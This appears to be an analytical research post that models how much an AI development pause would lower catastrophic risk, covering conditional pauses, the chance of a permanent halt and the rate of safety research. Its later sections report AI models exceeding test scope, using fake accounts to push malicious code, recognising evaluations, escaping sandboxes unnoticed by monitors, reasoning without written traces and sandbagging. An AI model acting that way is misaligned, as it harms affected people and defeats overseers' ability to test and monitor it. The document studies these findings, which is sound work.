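A simple calculation shows the attraction of a condition. Suppose the necessary research will take some unknown time after the pause begins, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years, and the agreement breaks down at a constant rate of 10 percent a year. The chance that the research finishes before a pause of at most D years ends is

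(1/10) × ∫(0 to D) e^(−0.1t) dt = 1 − e^(−0.1D)

for any D up to 10. A fixed pause of three years succeeds in 26 percent of cases. A pause that lasts until the research is done succeeds in 63 percent, even though the agreement has more time to fall apart.

The condition works only if someone can tell when it has been met. If regulators wrongly declared the problem solved at a rate of 10 percent a year, the conditional pause would succeed in 43 percent of cases. That is still better than the fixed-term pause, but the rates are invented, and regulators under commercial pressure might make such mistakes more often.

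Regulators could also be too strict. Barnett pointed out that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. He thought companies would not be able to prove a system safe within six months, and doubted that they could within decades. If so, requiring proof would amount to an indefinite ban. A reader replied that waiting decades would be well worth it for even a 20 percent chance of being 80 percent sure that AI was safe. Bostrom thinks a rule that permits development once it meets safety standards may be better in theory than an outright ban, but he expects that precise enough criteria would be hard to write.

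A second kind of condition for resuming development depends on what rivals do. Lifland wants the United States to pause before it negotiates, and to resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. The United States would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause might end while AI is still unsafe, which its supporters accept because they think it would be worse to pause alone and let a rival win.

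Companies face the same choice. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticizes the idea that a responsible company should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what follows if others keep racing. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the companies most concerned about alignment to save their lead for the last moment, when they could study AI that is close to superintelligence. A company that had already stopped permanently would not have that chance.

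Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company can stop on its own terms and resume training if nobody follows. During the pause, its capability researchers would move to alignment and products. Irving also disputes Alexander's view of the game theory, arguing that companies won't necessarily agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an outright one. A conditional agreement commits them to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually do, while a date is at least easy to recognize.

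### Pausing soon or saving the pause for later

How people choose to end a pause depends partly on whether they expect to get a second one. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has questioned the common view that a pause is a good idea but should come later. People who hold this view think better AI will help with safety research during a later pause. They also fear that pausing now would use up limited political support, or provoke a backlash if current models turn out to be harmless.

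Grace answers that governments need time to set up a pause, and AI development continues meanwhile. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability range takes only three months at full speed, so a pause that took three months to set up would come too late. Grace also thinks waiting until everyone is confident models are dangerous means starting far too late.

She expects a first pause to make a second one much more likely. Many people withhold support for a pause because they think it is impossible, and a working example would show them that it can be done. The first pause would also leave behind institutions and procedures. If she is right, an early pause reduces risk indirectly as well as directly, because it raises the chance of a later pause at a more dangerous time.

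Readers disagreed about what precedent an early pause would set. One mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic, after which support for strict public health measures may have fallen. Another replied that a halt to AI research would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown did. A third thought an early pause was about as likely to raise the chance of a later one as to lower it, especially if the early pause was unilateral and let China catch up.

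Suppose an early pause lowers risk by 2 percentage points and a later one would lower it by 10. If the early pause raises the chance of the later one from 30 to 40 percent, the total reduction is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 points. If it lowers that chance from 30 to 10 percent, the total is 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0. The political effect could therefore increase the benefit by half or cancel it. Grace calls her claims at least as likely as the ones she opposes but doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

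### The fear that a pause never ends

Barnett's 2023 essay was mainly about indefinite pauses. He divided past moratoria into those that scientists and governments soon lifted and those that lasted. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The second includes the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes, which remain in force. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was supposed to be three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out.

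These cases show that a temporary halt can become permanent, but they are too few, and too different from AI, to show how often that happens. One difference is that nobody could get rich quickly by testing a bomb in the atmosphere. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 percent was for restrictions that last more than ten years and have no fixed end date. It is not the chance of a permanent ban, since he said such restrictions need not last forever. It is also not the chance that a particular short pause would lead to a permanent ban.

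He suggested that the overhang could prolong a pause. If politicians know that capabilities will jump when they lift the restrictions, they have a reason to extend them. Each extension increases the overhang, which gives them more reason to extend again. The surplus of chips could therefore lead to either a reckless restart or an indefinite pause.

Bostrom suggests that societies might keep postponing superintelligence each time the launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off by another minute. This could happen even if everyone reasoned consistently, because each generation of decision-makers might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, so the danger is greatest when a single country or an international body decides.

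In Bostrom's account, how long a pause lasts depends partly on its form. If a leading company pauses by using up its lead, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence. A strictly enforced global ban is the hardest to evade and has the highest risk of becoming permanent, because development stops everywhere. Some supporters would welcome an indefinite pause. One version of the global pause that Alexander describes includes measures to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely.

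Barnett thought an indefinite pause would need something like a world government, because any country that defected could become enormously rich. He also expected better chips and algorithms to make training a dangerous system so cheap that enforcing the pause would require intrusive surveillance everywhere. One reader replied that people and governments would give up the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett did not find a permanent halt particularly plausible either. If both are right, a very long pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever, and developers would then resume with chips that had been getting cheaper for decades.

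wolajacy is more worried about permanence, on the ground that investors would be hard to win back after a pause. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, written 20 days earlier, takes the opposite view. She considers the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time low. Forever is a long time, she points out, and people are unlikely to forget a technology that would be so good for them. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Neither argument comes with a probability.

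The two posts partly concern different lengths of time. Lost momentum could easily delay AI by ten or twenty years. But if Moore's law continues, as wolajacy expects, the investment needed to restart keeps falling. At Barnett's rate, the price of a given amount of computation drops a thousandfold in 20 to 30 years. Many others could then afford a project that only the largest companies could afford at the start of the pause. A permanent halt would require something other than a loss of investment to keep all of them from trying.

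The overhang and the AI winter also make each other less likely. If investment collapses, fewer chips pile up and the restart is less abrupt. If investors keep buying chips throughout the pause, they probably expect development to resume. An opponent of pausing can fear both outcomes, but should not assign a high probability to both at once.

### What a small chance of a permanent halt costs

Estimates of catastrophic risk count a permanent halt to AI as a success. Whether it is one depends on what people value. The following illustration uses invented probabilities. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. A one-year pause lowers it by either 1 or 5 percentage points if development resumes, but adds a chance, e, that development never resumes. Let s be the risk after the pause and h the value of a permanent halt as a share of the value of a successful launch. Leaving out the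 cost of the year's delay, the pause is worthwhile if

(1 − e) × (1 − s) + e × h > 0.8

The first row of the table does include the harm from delay, with 1 percent of people dying during the year. It uses Bostrom's life expectancies of 1,400 years after a successful launch and 40 years without one.

| What counts | Value of a permanent halt | Highest acceptable e, if the pause removes 1 point | Highest acceptable e, if it removes 5 points |
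|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 3% of a success | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| All future people, if a halt loses nearly everything | 0% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| All future people, if a halt loses half | 50% | 3.2% | 14.3% |
| Only avoiding an AI catastrophe | 100% | any | any |

The first two rows are based on moral views that differ sharply on how bad delay is. But if the pause lowers risk by 5 percentage points, it is not worthwhile under either view once the chance of a permanent halt reaches 5 or 6 percent. For someone who thinks civilization needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, never building it is nearly as bad as extinction, even if a temporary delay does little harm.

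Someone who thinks humanity could have a good future without superintelligence would accept a much higher chance of a permanent halt. Someone who wants only to avoid an AI catastrophe would welcome a permanent halt, but that goal doesn't account for war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that might be worse without advanced AI.

The limits apply to how much the pause raises the chance of a permanent halt, not to the chance that society would ban superintelligence forever anyway. A short pause could even lower the chance of a permanent ban, for instance by preventing an accident that would have permanently turned the public against AI.

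## Alignment difficulty and how fast safety research lowers risk

Compliance matters, but the baseline risk and the rate at which safety research lowers it can by themselves produce most of the spread in the published answers. A simplified version of Gan's model contains nothing else except the length of the pause:

risk = 1 − exp(−H × exp(−s × d))

H is the cumulative hazard without a pause, d is the length of the pause in months, and s is the monthly safety rate. When s is 0.086, each month of the pause cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. The formula leaves out any danger during the pause. The table shows how much a 12-month pause lowers the risk, in percentage points.

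| Baseline risk | s = 0.0086 | s = 0.03 | s = 0.086 | s = 0.186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 11.7 | 28.1 | 42.8 |
| 75% | 3.6 | 13.0 | 36.0 | 61.2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 10.1 | 34.0 | 68.1 |

Gan fitted the 0.086 rate to the AI Futures Project's judgment about a risk cap. The 0.186 rate is for a laboratory that moves its freed compute into safety research, and the 0.0086 rate is a tenth of the fitted rate.

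The baseline risk matters much less above 50 percent than below it. When s is 0.086, the largest reduction is about 36 percentage points, at a baseline of 80 percent. When s is 0.0086, the largest is about 4 points, at a baseline of 65 percent. Two people who put the baseline at 50 and 90 percent should therefore expect similar reductions if they agree about how fast safety research lowers risk, but a tenfold disagreement about that speed would make their answers differ roughly tenfold.

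### Where the published estimates fall

The formula can also be solved for s, given a baseline, a delay and the risk that remains. The last column applies that rate to a 12-month pause from the same baseline.

| Estimate | Baseline | Delay | Risk afterward | Implied s | Points per 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, American risk cap | 75% | about 1 year | 40% | 0.083 | 35 |
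| Greenblatt, Plan E to Plan A | 75% | about 10 years | 7% | 0.025 | 11 |
| Lifland, Plan D to Plan A | 75% | 5 years | 28% | 0.024 | 10 |
| Greenblatt, pause once AIs can automate safety work | 30% | 2 years | 15–20% | 0.020–0.033 | 5–9 |
| Commenter on Christiano's post, treaty | 60% | a few years, taken as 3 | 50% | 0.008 | 3 |
| McAleese | 50% | 1 year | 49% | 0.002 | 1 |

If all these writers kept their own baselines but used the AI Futures Project's rate, a 12-month pause would reduce the risk by 18 to 35 points. If they kept their own rates but used its 75 percent baseline, the pause would reduce the risk by 1 to 35 points. So most of the disagreement among people who have published a figure for delay is about the rate, s.

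The baseline matters more for someone like Barnett, who puts the risk of extinction at 4 percent. A 12-month pause would lower that risk by 2.6 percentage points at the fitted rate and by 0.4 points at a tenth of that rate. Both reductions would look small to Greenblatt or Lifland, although the fitted rate is higher than either of theirs.

The implied rates are rough because the plans also differ in how hard people work on safety. For example, Lifland's step from Plan D to Plan C+ implies a rate of 0.092 over about six months, almost four times the rate for Plan A.

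Even a low rate can justify a pause. From a baseline of 20 percent, a rate of 0.0086 lowers risk by 1.8 percentage points in a year, which is more than the 0.1 to 1 point that Carlsmith requires. From a baseline of 4 percent, the same rate meets only the lower end of that range.

### Beliefs about alignment that make the rate high or low

People who expect steady work to solve alignment will choose a high rate. They expect researchers to find a fault in a model, fix it, and apply the fix to the next model, so each month removes part of the remaining danger. Experience so far gives this view some support. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. It described the choice between the values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and those of a median human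 as a close call. But evhub remained very worried about later models, on which the same methods might not work.

A high rate is also hard to reconcile with a high baseline. Laboratories do safety research even if there is no pause, so if that research works well, the baseline should already be fairly low. Someone who accepts both a 75 percent baseline and a rate of 0.086 has to think that alignment is solvable but the race leaves too little time to solve it.

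Others think progress in safety research depends on access to stronger models. Amodei's change of mind since 2023, for example, implies that s was close to zero then and is much higher now.

*The Problem*, an introduction to AI extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a similar premise but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that many of the problems of aligning superintelligence do not appear in systems weak enough to be safe, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively soon. If MIRI is right, the models that would raise s are too dangerous to study.

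The people who expect safety research to lower risk most slowly think the field lacks a basic theory. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from 100 years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. With that book, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is the ReLU, a function inside neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. It works much better than the sigmoid functions used earlier, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it, even though it is extremely simple.

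Suppose the missing theory would take 30 years to find on average, with the same chance of success in each year of searching, and would remove all the risk. A one-year pause would then have a 3.3 percent chance of producing the theory, so it would lower a 90 percent risk by 3 percentage points. The formula gives the same result when s is about 0.01.

Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic than that. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes him as no longer believing that today's civilization would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thinks its institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, and that people would need to become more intelligent first. On that view, s is almost zero for a pause of a year or two. The commenter replied that if Yudkowsky is right, policymakers can't tell, and suggested that he talk more about other reasons to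 pause.

### When the difficulty itself is uncertain

Many people are unsure how hard alignment is, and this uncertainty affects the value of a pause even if the baseline stays the same. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He does not claim that this figure is precise. It reflects fundamental disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

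A 50 percent risk can describe very different situations. The next table compares three for a 12-month pause. The breakdowns are invented, and Irving does not give one.

| What the 50 percent means | Reduction from the pause |
|---|---|
| The risk is 50% whatever the difficulty, and s is 0.086 | 28 points |
| Alignment is equally likely to be easy (2% risk) or hard (98% risk), and s is 0.086 in both cases | 12 points |
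| The same, but s is only 0.0086 if alignment is hard | 1 point |

A year of safety research can remove little risk if alignment is easy, because there is little to remove, and it leaves most of the risk in place if alignment is hard. Someone unsure about the difficulty therefore needs to estimate the reduction for each possibility and average the results, weighted by probability. evhub's essay includes a graph by Chris Olah that shows beliefs about alignment difficulty as distributions, which this calculation requires.

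### Misbehavior in successive models

In an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to the news site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

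Because of that disagreement, s cannot be calculated from such results. Suppose one model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs and its successor, six months later, in only 2 percent. If catastrophic hazard fell in proportion, s would be ln(10)/6, or 0.38 a month. That is more than four times the fitted rate, and a 12-month pause would cut a 75 percent risk to 1.4 percent. But the successor may detect 90 percent of the tests and behave well in those, yet misbehave as often as before in situations it classifies as real. The measured rate would still be 2 percent, but s would be zero.

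Awareness of testing is common in recent models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. MIRI raises the related worry that training against dangerous thoughts can hide them instead of removing them.

Even if the tests were perfect, the misbehavior that shows up in 43 runs may have different causes from the rare kind that could lead to a catastrophe. The improvement also came with new models, so it doesn't show how much researchers could learn during a pause, when the models would stay the same.

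### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to the right unit because they assess the danger of catastrophic harm directly. The company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The models also changed between the reports, so the higher rating doesn't show how much safety research achieved. If the models became three times as dangerous in six months while research reduced the hazard at a rate of 0.086 per month, the hazard would rise by 79 percent. It would rise by the same amount if the models became 79 percent more dangerous and the research had no effect.

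The ratings are also given in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It gives four arguments for this, each of which alone supports at most "unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. The report also acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a value of s measured on today's models would be a poor guide to later ones.

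*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the company's case that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right about why the risk was low, the low rating is hardly evidence about s, since models with such limited capabilities would pose little danger even if safety research had achieved nothing.

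### Models that are harder to monitor

In its results from December, AISI reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing any reasoning. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less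 than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models advance, though it describes its measures as imperfect proxies. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write.

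These results don't measure s. A model that escapes a weak sandbox when told to is not trying to take over the world, and a threefold rise in undetected escapes need not mean a threefold rise in catastrophic risk. The results are more relevant to how long safety knowledge stays useful, because methods that depend on written reasoning will protect people less from models that don't need to write it down. If half of what researchers learn in a pause becomes useless before the dangerous stage, a rate of 0.086 is effectively 0.043, and the reduction from a 75 percent baseline falls from 36 percentage points to 19. However, a pause would also give researchers time to adapt monitoring methods to the models.

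### AI systems as alignment researchers

Many advocates of a slowdown expect AIs to do much of the alignment research. Carlsmith points out that the length of a pause would still matter, because the AIs would need time too. How much they could speed up the work is hard to measure. Anthropic shared extensive private data about AI research in general for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

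In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Alignment research might speed up less than AI research as a whole. Suppose AIs do 80 percent of the alignment work ten times as fast, while the other 20 percent depends on human judgment and continues at its current speed. The work would then go about 3.6 times as fast overall, and even infinitely fast AIs could not make it more than five times as fast. Applied to a rate of 0.0086 and a baseline risk of 75 percent, this speedup would raise the reduction from 3.6 points to about 13. The share that needs human judgment could be large, since it is easier to check that code runs than that an argument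 for safety is sound.

The AIs might also do the work badly on purpose. Anthropic's report treats "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly underperforms across many tasks, as a separate threat. Even an exact measurement of the speedup would give only the amount of research done per month, and calculating s also requires knowing how much hazard each piece of research removes.

### How the stage of a pause changes the rate

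Stronger models can raise s, the rate at which safety research lowers risk, but they are also more dangerous to keep running, and the simplified formula leaves out that danger. Bostrom's illustrative assumptions, applied to a 20 percent risk, imply that s is about 0.005 before the dangerous system exists and 0.11 in the first few months afterward. Gan's formula implies that another month of waiting lowers the total risk only if s exceeds the monthly hazard of standing still divided by the cumulative hazard still ahead.

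The table applies this condition to the 18-month takeoff, assuming that development afterward continues along its original path.

| Month of takeoff | Capability range covered | Monthly hazard of standing still | Hazard still ahead | Lowest s at which waiting helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.002 | 1.39 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 29% | 0.018 | 1.23 | 0.014 |
| 15.1 | 50% | 0.053 | 1.04 | 0.051 |
| 17.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

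The fitted rate of 0.086 is high enough to justify waiting until shortly after the halfway point of the takeoff. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the rate s would be about 0.21 at the 80 percent mark, only half the rate needed to justify waiting then. Greenblatt's two-year pause implies a rate of 0.020 to 0.033, which in this scenario would justify waiting only until about month 13 or 14, unless developers made the models safer to keep running.

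They might do that by withdrawing the latest model from customers and letting only researchers use it, in a secure facility. If this removed nine tenths of the hazard during a pause, the rate required at the 80 percent mark would fall from 0.42 to 0.042, and the fitted rate would be enough. The case for a late pause therefore depends on containment as well as on s, and AISI's sandbox tests are more relevant to containment than to s.
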